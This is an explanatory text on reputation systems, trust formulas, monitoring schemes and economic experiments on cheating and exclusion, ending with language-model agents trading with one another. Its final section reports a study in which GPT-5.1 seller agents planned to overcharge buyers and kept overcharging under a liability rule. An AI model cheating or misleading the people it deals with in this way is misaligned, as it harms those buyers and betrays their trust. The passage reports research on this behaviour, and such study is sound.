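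Whether a buyer should deal with a seller depends on the price and the value of the goods as well as the seller's score. Suppose a buyer has to pay $10 in advance for a file that is worth $12 to it. If the seller's score is 0.75, the buyer can expect $9 of value, so it should refuse. Another buyer, to whom the file is worth $15, can expect $11.25 and should buy. Both would refuse a newcomer with a score of 0.5, and if every buyer did the same, no newcomer would ever make a first sale.

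Buyers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Bergstra and Burgess list four ways a promise can end: the agent keeps, breaks or withdraws it, or it goes out of date. A seller that reports a broken server after two hours has withdrawn its promise, which is better than silence but worse than delivery. Jøsang and Ismail allow for this by letting a buyer split its feedback, for example into half a success and half a failure. Buyers can also give more weight to expensive transactions, so that a hundred trivial sales do not outweigh one serious fraud.

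The rule's largest assumption is that a seller delivers with a fixed probability. This suits a seller whose server sometimes fails, but not one that is honest only until a large order arrives. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other favourably.

### Old evidence and other agents' reports

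A seller's behavior may change, so recent evidence should count for more. Jøsang and Ismail use a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1, by which the buyer multiplies its old totals before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.9, eight deliveries followed by two failures give a score of 0.66, while the reverse order gives 0.79. Without forgetting, both records score 0.75.

Forgetting makes the score fall faster when a good seller turns bad. Suppose a seller delivers 25 times and then starts to cheat everyone. Without forgetting, its score takes 25 failures to fall to 0.5, but with a forgetting factor of 0.9 it is below 0.5 after seven. The drawback is that the buyer never has the equivalent of more than ten results to go on, so even a perfect seller can't score more than about 0.92.

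Because old results fade only when new ones arrive, a seller that every buyer avoids keeps its bad score until one of them takes a chance on it. Temporary exclusion can work better when honest sellers sometimes fail to deliver. A designer who wants it has to make old results fade with time instead.

A buyer can also use reports from other agents, called witnesses. In the simplest version, it adds the successes and failures they report to those it has seen itself. Jøsang and Ismail also give a version that scales down each report according to the witness's own reputation. Suppose a buyer has no record with a seller, and a witness with three good results and no bad ones reports 8 deliveries and 2 failures. The buyer counts the report as 1.6 successes and 0.4 failures, which gives the seller a score of 0.65 instead of 0.75. If the witness has no record at all, the buyer ignores the report and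 the score stays at 0.5. The buyer can therefore disregard a distrusted witness, but it never treats the witness's report as evidence of the opposite.

A reliable seller may still be an unreliable witness, especially about its competitors. TRAVOS, another system that uses the beta distribution, instead compares a witness's report about an agent with the buyer's own later experience of that agent.

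### Combining several kinds of evidence

A buyer that has just joined a marketplace has no experience of its own and may not know any witnesses. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *FIRE*, designed a system for this situation. It needs no central record-keeper, because agents with different owners may not trust one. To assess a data seller, a buyer using FIRE would go through these steps:

1. It looks up its own past ratings of the seller, which run from −1 to +1.
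2. It applies any general rules from its owner, such as "ordinary sellers deliver slightly lower quality than they agreed".
3. It asks agents it knows for their ratings. Those that have none can refer it to others, up to a set number of referrals.
4. It asks the seller for references, which are signed ratings from earlier customers.
5. It combines the four results, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

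A seller's average rating is less reliable if it comes from few ratings or if the ratings disagree. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) describes the fuller version of the system, in which ratings also lose weight with age, for example by half every five days. If all of an avoided seller's ratings age together, their average stays the same but becomes less reliable, so other evidence can gradually outweigh it.

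The seller chooses which references to show, so the references will usually be favourable. Suppose a buyer's own dealings with the seller produce a value of −0.4 with a reliability of 0.6, and the references produce +0.9 with a reliability of 0.3. The combined value is about 0.03, so a few good references have cancelled out a bad experience. If the buyer's owner makes references count half as much, the combined value falls to −0.14.

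FIRE's designers tested it in a simulation with 100 service providers, of which 10 were good, 55 ordinary, 10 bad and 25 erratic. A different group of 500 customers used each method of choosing a provider. Those using FIRE gained about 40 per cent more than those using SPORAS, a system with one central score per agent, and customers who chose at random did worst. References were especially useful to newcomers. In the 2006 study, customers relying only on their own experience gained less after 100 dealings than customers with references did after five.

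The simulation's design favoured FIRE in two ways. Service got worse with distance, so a faraway customer's rating was a poor guide, and FIRE gives extra weight to an agent's own experience. All the agents also reported honestly, which Huynh and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for an open system. The simulation shows that avoidance can protect customers, but not that it deters cheating, because the providers did not improve when customers left them. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) likewise describe the incentive for good behaviour as a side effect of reputation scores, whose basic purpose is to help people choose partners.

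In the 2006 version, customers also sometimes try an unknown provider instead of the best one they know, which gives newcomers a chance. The probability depends on the gain they expect from each provider and on a "temperature" that falls over time. A customer that expects a gain of 4 from the known provider and 2 from an unknown one tries the unknown one 27 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2, but only 2 per cent of the time at 0.5. Customers therefore accept lower expected gains mostly early on, when they can still use what they learn.

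### Trust passed through a network

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, produces one score for each agent from everybody's experience. It works as follows:

1. Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with every other agent from its good ones, and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. It divides each result by the total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1.
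3. It asks the agents it trusts whom they trust, and weights each answer by its trust in the agent that gave it.
4. The agents repeat the third step until the scores settle.

Suppose a buyer gives 0.8 of its trust to Ann and 0.2 to Ben. Ann gives half of her trust to the data seller and Ben gives it none. The buyer's second-hand trust in the seller is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.4. If the agents repeat this calculation enough times, they all arrive at the same scores, whatever scores they started with.

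A group of cheats could trust only one another and so collect trust without passing any on. To limit this, EigenTrust gives a fixed share of trust at every step to a few agents chosen in advance, such as the network's founders. In symbols, the scores t satisfy

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

where C is the table of who trusts whom, p divides trust among the chosen agents, and a is their fixed share. The method is only as good as that choice, and in an open system the owners may not agree on whom to choose.

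An EigenTrust score is a share of the network's trust, not a probability. Because the scores add up to 1, the average score among 1,000 agents is 0.001, however honest they are. EigenTrust also replaces negative results with zero, so an agent with a terrible record can look the same as a newcomer. It is therefore better for picking a good partner than for identifying a bad one.

| Method | What the score means | Score of an agent nobody knows | Main assumption |
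|---|---|---|---|
| Beta rule | Chance that the agent keeps its next promise | 0.5 | Past conduct will continue |
| FIRE | Expected rating, from −1 to +1, with a reliability | Set by the owner's rules, if any apply | Reports are honest |
| EigenTrust | Share of the network's trust | 0 | The agents chosen in advance are honest |

All three also assume that an agent keeps the same identity. The beta rule is the most convenient for a buyer deciding whether a $10 file is worth the risk, because the buyer can multiply the score directly by the file's value.

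### What an agent has found and what it has heard

In *Reputation in Artificial Societies* (2002), Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci separate image from reputation, which these formulas tend to mix. An agent's *image* of another is its own evaluation, such as "this seller is unreliable". A *reputation* is what people say, as in "they say this seller is unreliable". An agent can know about a reputation without believing it, and can pass it on without vouching for it. In a later chapter, *Reputation*, Paolucci and Conte argue that most theories give too little attention to how reputations are passed on.

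How far a buyer should trust a report depends partly on whether the speaker is describing their own experience or repeating what others say. The buyer can hold someone responsible for falsely saying "I bought from this seller and got nothing." Someone who says "I've heard it's a cheat" takes much less responsibility, so such talk spreads easily whether or not it is true.

Hearsay can also distort the score. Jøsang and Ismail require reports to be independent, so that nobody counts the same experience twice. Suppose the data seller has made 8 deliveries and missed 2, and both failures affected one buyer. If three other agents repeat that buyer's complaint as though it were their own, the record appears to contain 8 failures, and the score drops from 0.75 to 0.5. A program can avoid this by storing who had each experience as well as who reported it. If it cannot trace a rumour to anyone's experience,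 it should probably check the seller more closely rather than refuse to deal with them.

### Checking more often

*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* gives a rule for such checks: the less an agent trusts a supplier, the more often it should check on it. Suppose a buyer subscribes to hourly weather records. It could compare every record with another source, or one a day, or none. Burgess's formula for the checking rate v is

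v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk)/ρ)

Here V_S is the buyer's assessment of the seller's side of the bargain, and V_R is its assessment of its own effort in receiving what the seller promised. The risk term is the part of the gap between them that the buyer accepts without checking, and ρ sets the scale. If the gap remaining after subtracting the risk quadruples, the checking rate doubles. If V_S is higher than V_R, the buyer need not check. As a last resort, the buyer can stop dealing with the seller and look for another.

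Most of this is a modelling assumption. Burgess treats trustworthiness as potential energy and checking as kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. The square root in the formula comes from that analogy, not from data about how agents behave. The units are also arbitrary, so a designer would have to choose a scale before using the formula to calculate checks per day.

It is reasonable for a buyer to check a seller more when it trusts the seller less, and this gives the buyer an option between full trust and exclusion. Burgess adds that some agents can do less checking than others, since a battery-powered vehicle has to save more energy than a program in a data centre. But a seller could exploit the rule by behaving well until buyers stop checking, so a buyer would be safer if it kept making some random checks whatever the seller's record.

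### Paying agents to check

An agent that checks for violations does the work alone, though every agent benefits. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes paying agents tokens to check. In its example, agents post material on a website that forbids abusive comments and copyrighted pictures. An agent pays one token to post. Another agent can volunteer to check the post before it appears, and earns tokens only if it finds a violation.

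First suppose that violations are accidental and occur in one post in five. An agent that checks a post and finds a violation receives five tokens, so it earns one token per check on average. These tokens come from a randomly chosen agent, which keeps the total constant. Agents need tokens to post, so those running low have a reason to volunteer as checkers. Alechina and colleagues prove that, with enough sufficiently patient agents, there is a near-equilibrium in which every post is checked and no violation gets through.

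This fails when agents break the rule on purpose. If checking stopped every violation, nobody would attempt one. Checkers would then earn nothing and stop checking, and violations would become worthwhile again. So perfect enforcement is impossible, although the designer can make violations as rare as it likes.

Suppose a good post is worth 1 to the agent and a bad post is worth κ. The system checks each post with probability 1 − 1/κ, so a bad post gets through with probability 1/κ and is worth an average of κ × 1/κ = 1. Agents then gain nothing by breaking the rule. The system raises the checking rate if violations become more common than the designer wants and lowers it if they become rarer, because the checkers need to have a few violations to find.

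The data seller earns five times as much from cheating as from an honest sale, so κ would be 5 and the system would have to check 80 per cent of its deliveries. In that system, the only penalty for a bad post is that it does not appear. The threat of lost business reduces the need for checks. By the formula in the previous section, a seller with a discount factor of 0.9 stays honest if buyers detect 44 per cent of breaches and all leave when they detect one, even though the seller keeps the $10 from every breach.

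The researchers also simulated the token system with 1,000 agents, two tokens per agent and a violation in every fifth post. Over a million rounds, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the theoretical prediction. Even from an extreme starting point, it settled after about five rounds per agent. The simulation shows that the supply of tokens is stable, but it doesn't test whether self-interested owners would choose to check, because the researchers programmed the agents to volunteer whenever they had fewer than five tokens. The scheme also needs violations that are quick to prove, and an invented temperature is harder to prove quickly than a copied picture.

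### Simulations of shared blacklists

*Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998) tested whether simple software agents that follow a rule can compete with cheats by warning one another. *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms* (Hales, 2002) describes and repeats the experiment. Fifty agents move around a grid of 100 squares that holds 25 items of food. Each item belongs to the agent nearest to it when it appears. An agent needs time to prepare its food, and meanwhile a neighbour can attack and take it.

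Half the agents follow a rule against attacking an agent that has its own food, and the other half, the cheats, attack anyone who isn't stronger. In one version, a rule-follower remembers which agents have attacked it while it had its own food and stops respecting their property. In another, rule-followers also share their lists of attackers when they meet. The table gives each group's total energy at the end, averaged over 100 runs. Hales let the agents act one at a time instead of simultaneously.

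| What rule-followers do | Original: rule-followers | Original: cheats | Hales: rule-followers | Hales: cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect all owners | 2,634 | 5,897 | 2,800 | 5,384 |
| Remember their own attackers | 3,764 | 5,973 | 2,870 | 5,329 |
| Remember and share blacklists | 4,734 | 4,968 | 3,880 | 4,317 |

Sharing information about cheats made a large difference in both studies, whereas private memory hardly helped in Hales's. A rule-follower that relies on its own memory has to be attacked by every cheat before it knows them all, but sharing lets one victim warn the rest. Castelfranchi and colleagues concluded that gossip may be what makes rule-following competitive, although the cheats still finished slightly ahead.

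In this simulation, rule-followers punished cheats by attacking them in return, not by refusing to deal with them, so the cheats lost the protection of the rule. The agents never lied or removed a name from a blacklist, and the cheats could not decide to behave better. The results therefore concern how rule-followers can share the losses from cheating, not whether cheats reform.

Hales then had each victim blacklist every member of its attacker's group after a single attack. When all the cheats were in one group and all the rule-followers in the other, the rule-followers who shared information won by 4,559 to 3,730. When Hales swapped one agent from each group, these rule-followers lost by 3,993 to 4,146. One cheat was enough to discredit all the rule-followers in its group, who then began to attack each other. A marketplace should therefore be careful about blacklisting every seller that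 runs the same software. Blacklisting them all makes sense if the software makes them cheat, but not if many sellers, honest or not, simply happen to use it.

Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer studied a penalty closer to exclusion, in which agents in a network block those that break a rule. In *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (2010), they found that violations fell when more agents enforced the rule and when the enforcers blocked more strictly. The shape of the network also mattered. An agent with three neighbours is cut off only if all three block it, because any neighbour that doesn't can still connect it to the rest of the network. These agents, too, were programs with fixed ways of behaving.

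One advantage of blocking is that an agent loses little by doing it, whereas punishing others can involve a large loss. In *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2008) simulated 100 agents in a park, half of whom dropped litter. Some of the others punished any litterer they met, which lowered their own scores, and a litterer stopped after enough punishments. When a quarter of all agents punished and lost 0.1 each time, littering died out. When they lost 1 each time, their scores fell and they began to litter too, until everyone did. When only a tenth of the agents punished, littering took over even if they lost just 0.1 each time, unless a public bulletin announced that the park was dirty and prompted others to start punishing.

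## Does refusing to deal keep people honest?

The simulated cheats could not reform when others blocked them, but people can change their behaviour when they stand to lose business. Economists have looked for this effect in online auctions, laboratory markets and the letters of medieval merchants. They have also studied what happens when people fine cheats at their own expense instead of refusing to deal with them.

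### What a good record is worth on eBay

The threat of losing a good record deters a seller only if the record is worth something. On the auction site eBay, buyers usually paid before receiving the goods. After each sale, buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) ran a controlled experiment to measure what these ratings were worth to a seller.

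One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established dealer in old postcards, with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new seller accounts and put together 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new one. He packed, shipped and answered questions in the same way for every lot, so buyers had little except the sellers' records to tell them apart.

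The established account sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new accounts 56 per cent. Allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 per cent more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1 to 19 per cent. Some of the premium may have come from old customers rather than from the public score. People who had rated the dealer before the experiment accounted for 24 per cent of the bidding on the established account's lots and 11 per cent on the new accounts' lots.

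A premium of this size is a fairly weak deterrent. Suppose the data seller can charge $10 with a good record but only $9.25 as a newcomer. If cheating once cost it only those 75 cents on every later sale, its discount factor would have to be at least 0.91 for honesty to pay, compared with 0.8 if all its buyers left. Resnick and colleagues do not claim the premium is large enough to keep eBay sellers honest. They did not know how much a seller could make by cheating, or how often it could cheat before ruining its record.

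They also gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings, with complaints that goods were not as described, and sold 35 more pairs of lots. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and the clean accounts sold 16, and the complaints had no measurable effect on price. Buyers had reason to pay attention to them, because in earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 2.5 per cent of sales went wrong if the seller already had one neutral or negative rating, compared with 0.7 per cent if it had none.

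The researchers' main guess is that buyers never saw the complaints. The auction page showed only positive ratings minus negative ones, and buyers had to click through to find out more. But the sample was small, and the complaints may have looked suspicious because they came from accounts with no ratings.

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed the histories of eBay sellers and found a much larger effect. A typical seller's sales grew by 5 per cent a week before its first negative rating and shrank by 8 per cent a week afterwards. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller that started with 100 sales a week would end with 43 instead of 163. Further negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and did much less damage.

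This was not an experiment, so the rating may not have caused the whole fall. A seller whose service is getting worse will probably get complaints and lose customers at the same time. The two studies may also differ because of what buyers could see, since a record can help buyers avoid a cheat only if they look at it. According to Resnick and colleagues, an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's paper found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

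Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left. This fits the prediction that a seller will cheat when it knows it is about to close, although a business in trouble may also deliver badly without meaning to.

### Strangers, ratings and lasting partners

Studies of eBay cannot show how people would have behaved there without ratings. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, compared trading with and without ratings in a laboratory, with 144 students in three markets of 48. The students played 30 rounds, half of them as buyers and half as sellers.

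In each round, a buyer could pay a seller for an imaginary item or keep the money. If the buyer didn't buy, both earned 35 cents. If the buyer paid and the seller shipped, both earned 50 cents. If the seller took the money and shipped nothing, it earned 70 cents and the buyer got nothing. A buyer should buy only if the seller is at least 70 per cent likely to ship. A seller gains 20 cents by cheating but loses 15 cents for every later buyer that refuses to deal, so two refusals make cheating unprofitable.

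In the first market, buyers met a different seller each time and knew nothing about them. In the second, buyers also met strangers, but a computer showed them every shipping decision each seller had made. In the third, the same two people traded with each other throughout.

| Market | How often buyers bought | How often they bought from a seller with no sales yet | Completed trades, relative to strangers |
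|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 37% | 65% | 1 |
| Strangers with feedback | 56% | 77% | 2.8 |
| Lasting partners | 83% | 93% | about 5 |

Without feedback, sellers shipped only about 36 per cent of the time, and trade soon dwindled. A third of the students in that market earned less than they would have with no trade at all. In the market with feedback, no student did that badly. Each market ran only three times, so the difference in buying between these two is statistically uncertain, but the difference in completed trades is clearer.

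Most of this honesty depended on future business. Everyone knew when the game would end, and in the last two rounds trade collapsed in both the feedback and the partners markets. A few sellers shipped even when they had nothing to gain, which Bolton and colleagues attribute to an intrinsic willingness to be trustworthy.

Standard game theory predicts that feedback will keep sellers as honest as a lasting partnership does. A seller that will lose its next sale if it doesn't ship has the same reason to ship whether the next buyer is an old customer or a stranger who has read its record. The experiment contradicts this prediction, and Bolton and colleagues give two explanations.

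Somebody has to try out new sellers. In the feedback market, buyers earned 31 cents on average when they bought from a seller with no record, less than the 35 cents they got for not buying. They earned 40 cents when the seller had shipped its last order and 17 cents when it hadn't. A buyer therefore does best to let others test new sellers. In a partnership, the buyer who takes the first risk also uses what that purchase reveals about the seller.

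The other explanation is that cheated buyers became more suspicious of all sellers, including those with good records. Honest sellers therefore bore part of the damage from other sellers' breaches, and part of the benefit of an honest delivery went to competitors. In a partnership, the seller bore all the damage and kept all the benefit.

Buyers in the feedback market were also rather forgiving. They bought 65 per cent of the time from a seller that had shipped its last order, and still bought 33 per cent of the time from one that hadn't, which cost them 17 cents a purchase.

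In the experiment, the computer recorded every outcome truthfully and without any effort from the buyer, which makes feedback look better than it is. But each buyer met only one seller per round, so refusing to deal meant giving up any chance of trade, which probably makes feedback look worse. When several sellers compete for the same buyer in the laboratory, the gap between ratings and lasting partnerships largely closes, because the buyer can refuse one seller and still buy from another.

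### The Maghribi traders and the courts

The best-known historical case is a group of Jewish merchants with roots in the Maghreb, the western part of North Africa, who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt might send pepper to an agent in Sicily, who would sell it and report the price. The merchant could not check the report directly. Many of the group's letters survive because its members left old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, in case they contained the name of God.

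Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, used the letters to argue that a "coalition" of merchants kept the agents honest. An agent who cheated one member could expect to lose the others' business too, so the merchants did not have to rely on courts, which had limited power to enforce their contracts.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, defends this account with several cases. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. He complained in letters that a former associate was ashamed to receive mail from him and that nobody would go into business with him. In Palermo, Khallūf ben Mūsā sold another merchant's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain with that merchant, although no law required it and he was planning to do less business with him. Greif infers that Khallūf was protecting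 his reputation among the other traders.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject the whole account. They find that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents, and that none of the examples shows that a coalition existed. They point out, for instance, that a published translation of Abūn's letter mentions a court. Some of the traders had a network of trusted associates that helped with enforcement, but Edwards and Ogilvie think it supplemented the law.

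Greif replies that the original word is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered, such as an audience hall. He has never denied that the Maghribis went to court. Courts settled accounts, registered agreements and made cheating public. But he claims that they were not what made a merchant willing to trust a distant agent. In all the works his critics cite, he counts only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts, and none in a Muslim court.

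Lawsuits may have been more common than the few surviving records suggest, because those records come from a synagogue's store of old papers, where one would not expect to find a Muslim court's files. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif notes that his critics first called the law the traders' main way of enforcing contracts, but by 2012 said that the evidence was too thin to judge its relative importance. That is a weaker claim, but the same gaps in the evidence also make it hard to be confident that the traders relied mainly on reputation.

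Another of the disputed cases suggests that courts and reputation worked together. Around 1040, Ya‘qūb ibn ‘Allān of Fustat accused a Tunisian agent, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Ya‘qūb appealed to a Jewish court several times without success, then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. People in Tunisia turned against Yaḥyā, and his debtors withheld payment. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute this hostility to a separate debt. Greif attributes it to the accusation, which on his reading the court helped to publicise even though it could not make Yaḥyā pay.

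Greif also compares the Maghribis with the merchants of Genoa, who relied more on courts. Among the Maghribis, 71 per cent of regular traders acted both as merchants and as agents for others, compared with 21 per cent in Genoa. One would expect this if reputation mattered across the whole group, because an agent who also has goods in other people's hands has more to lose. About 15 per cent of the content of the Maghribi letters concerns the conduct of other traders. These patterns support the theory but do not prove it, since the two groups differed in many other ways.

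News did not have to reach every trader. *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (Bernstein 2019) draws on more than 200 of the letters and describes the Maghribis as a small-world network, in which clusters of people who know each other well are joined by a smaller number of links. Gossip collects within each trading centre and crosses the sea along those links, which takes much less communication than keeping everyone fully informed. Bernstein concludes that such a network could have supported the trade with little or no help from public courts. This shows that the arrangement was possible, but not how much the Maghribis depended on it.

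### Who pays for punishment?

The Maghribis could punish a cheat by taking their business elsewhere. In other situations, people can punish someone only by spending their own money or effort. Economists usually study this with a *public goods game*, in which members of a group decide how much to pay into a common fund.

In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units a round. Each unit paid in returned 0.4 units to every member, so the group received 1.6 units in total but the contributor lost 0.6. If all four students paid in everything, each ended up with 32 units. If one kept all 20 units while the others paid in theirs, that *free rider* ended up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

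In half of the rounds, students could see what the others had contributed and pay to fine them. Each unit a student spent took three units from the person they chose. No two students were in the same group twice.

In the last round without fines, about 59 per cent of the students contributed nothing, whereas in the last round with fines, about 39 per cent contributed everything and most of the rest contributed a large share. In an earlier experiment, Fehr and Gächter had found that groups whose members stayed together cooperated almost fully when they could fine each other.

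These results are surprising because a selfish student would never pay to fine someone else. The free rider gains 12 units by keeping their money, so a fine of 12 removes the gain and costs the punishers 4 units in total. A contributor who leaves the fining to others saves their share of those 4 units and still benefits if the free rider starts contributing. This is the *second-order free-rider problem*, in which people who contribute to the common fund may still leave others to punish those who don't.

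Changing the groups each round made the problem as severe as possible, because a punisher would never meet the reformed free rider again. Yet more than four in five students paid to fine someone at least once. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders. Emotion therefore motivated some punishment that self-interest could not, though such punishment is not always useful, since people sometimes fine those who contribute.

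It is less clear that punishers gain from punishing. Anna Dreber, David Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners Don't Punish*, had 104 people play a repeated game in pairs, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. In one version, a player could pay 1 unit to give the partner 2, take 1 unit from the partner, or punish the partner by paying 1 unit to make them lose 4. A control group played without the punishment option.

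Players cooperated more when punishment was possible, but on average they earned no more, because the fines cancelled the gains from the extra cooperation. A single punishment destroyed 5 units, as much as the pair could earn in two and a half rounds of cooperation. The players who earned the most rarely punished anyone. When a partner cheated them, they tended to stop cooperating, which hurt the partner less than a fine but cost the players themselves nothing.

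Dreber and colleagues' games were short, which may have understated the benefits of punishment. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, by Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008), compared public goods games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the long games, groups that could punish ended up better off than groups that couldn't. Once everyone took the threat seriously, people rarely had to carry it out, so the fines cost little while cooperation continued.

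### When walking away costs nothing

Exclusion can be as effective as fines. In *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2005), Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman let members of a large group expel others by majority vote after seeing what they had contributed. Expelled members had to play in a separate group with less money. Contributions rose to nearly all that members had, and groups earned significantly more than groups without expulsion.

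When a group votes, no member has to enforce the rule alone. But the members in this experiment could not remove anyone by themselves. The experimenters' software counted the votes and moved the losers, as an online marketplace can when it suspends an account. The experiment is therefore better evidence for suspension by a platform than for separate decisions by individual buyers.

For *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (2011), Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis recruited 785 people online and connected them in networks of about 20. In each round, a player either cooperated, paying 50 units per neighbour to give each one 100, or did nothing. In some networks, players could also regularly break links or form new ones after learning what the other person had done in the previous round.

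Cooperation declined when the links were fixed, when the experimenters reshuffled them at random, and when players could change only a few of them. It stayed high when players could change their links often. They tended to drop people who had not cooperated and connect with people who had.

Nobody had to be public-spirited to carry out this punishment. A cooperator linked to a free rider pays 50 units a round and receives nothing, so breaking the link saves the cooperator 50 and deprives the free rider of the 100 it was receiving. The cooperator gains by breaking the link whatever anyone else does, so there is no second-order free-rider problem, in which people leave the punishing to others.

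It is easy to see why a victim would stop dealing with a cheat, but harder to see why a merchant the cheat never harmed would do the same, particularly if the cheat is as capable as anyone else. Greif's explanation is that if other merchants refuse to hire a known cheat, the cheat has little future business to lose and is therefore more likely to cheat whoever does hire him. This explanation does not depend on loyalty to the group or on any assumption that people who cheat once have worse characters.

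The same reasoning applies to the data seller. With ten equally good customers and a discount factor of 0.9, the seller will stay honest if it would lose all ten by cheating, but not if it would lose only one. So if nine have already left because of an earlier breach, the tenth should expect to be cheated next and should leave too.

This works only if buyers expect one another to leave. If they all believe that only the cheated buyer will react, the seller still has nine customers' business to lose, so a buyer it has never harmed has no reason to leave. Greif calls the first belief collectivist and the second individualistic. Each is self-confirming, so a marketplace may need to convince buyers that others will act on a seller's record, as well as publish it.

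A cheat might try to win buyers back with a discount. Suppose a file is worth $12 to a buyer, who thinks a trusted seller has a 95 per cent chance of delivering it and a known cheat has a 50 per cent chance. Buying from the trusted seller at $10 gives the buyer an expected gain of $1.40. To match that, the cheat would have to charge no more than $4.60. An honest delivery costs the cheat $8, so a buyer who sees such a low price can conclude that the seller does not intend to deliver.

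A buyer loses a lot by refusing to deal with a cheat when the cheat is the only supplier or the alternatives are much worse. Each buyer would then prefer to keep buying while the others boycott the cheat. In a public goods game with a fixed group, a member who punishes a free rider by no longer contributing also harms the honest members.

Refusing to deal solves the second-order problem of who will punish a cheat, but a similar problem remains because somebody still has to tell the others. A buyer saves money by leaving a cheat, but writing a report takes time and mainly helps others. Taking a chance on a newcomer also mainly helps others. Resnick and colleagues cite an earlier finding that half of eBay's buyers left ratings anyway, and compare leaving a rating to saying thank you.

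### From people to programs

The findings that depend on self-interest apply most readily to software agents. A program needs no anger to cut a link that loses it 50 units a round, or to avoid a seller that has no future sales to lose. A program that looks ahead would be at least as likely as a student to cheat in a known final round, so a marketplace should not rely on sellers to ship out of decency, as a few did at the end of Bolton and colleagues' experiment.

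Programs may be better than people at avoiding cheats. Some eBay buyers apparently never clicked through to the complaints, which saved them a few seconds, but a program can read a seller's complete record before every purchase with almost no effort. The first negative rating could then reduce the seller's sales within minutes. However, if most buyers run the same software, they may all stop buying from an honest seller at the same time after a single accident. Human buyers would react more slowly and less uniformly.

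Autonomous agents lack people's good manners and indignation unless somebody builds them in. Half of eBay's buyers wrote ratings without being paid, and most of the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment paid to fine strangers. An agent that only serves its owner would do neither. A designer has to make up for this, for example by recording deliveries automatically, as the laboratory computer did, or by paying agents to report, as in the token system for monitoring posts. Automatic records work only for breaches that the marketplace can detect.

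Human traders were also easier to recognise than programs are. Abūn could not trade under a new identity, because the Maghribis knew one another's families and home towns, while a program's owner may be able to open another account in seconds. Participants in the laboratory experiments also had fixed identities, and they mostly played for a few cents a round, so the results are weak evidence of how a program would behave if it could steal a large sum and disappear.

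Language models are a harder case than programs that maximise profit. They learned from human writing, including much about grudges, gossip and second chances, so they may react to a broken promise more like the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments than like a profit-maximising program.

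## Do language-model agents respond to reputation and exclusion?

To test whether language-model agents respond to reputation and exclusion, researchers have begun letting them trade with one another. If sellers in such a market keep cheating, the likely explanations are that they ignore their future sales, that buyers go on dealing with cheats, or that the records give buyers too little information. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so it matters which one an experiment supports.

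### A market where the seller knows best

A driver whose car won't start may not know whether it needs a new engine or a new fuse. Economists call services like car repair *credence goods*, because buyers have to take the seller's word for what they need. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) built a market for credence goods with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing every buyer and seller.

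Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the sellers can tell which. A thorough treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A buyer gains 10, minus the price, if the treatment works, and loses the price if it doesn't. Staying out of the market earns the buyer 1.6. Sellers can cheat in three ways:

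- *Undertreatment* is giving the cheap treatment for a big problem.
- *Overtreatment* is giving the thorough treatment for a small problem.
- *Overcharging* is giving the cheap treatment at the price of the thorough one.

When the agents met only once, sellers with no stated goal planned to give every buyer the cheap treatment at the higher price. The buyers stayed away, and the market collapsed. Under a liability rule, which obliged sellers to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer took part, though the sellers still overcharged. The software enforced this rule by making undertreatment impossible, which is regimentation rather than liability, so the result doesn't show whether the fear of paying damages would deter a seller that was free to undertreat.

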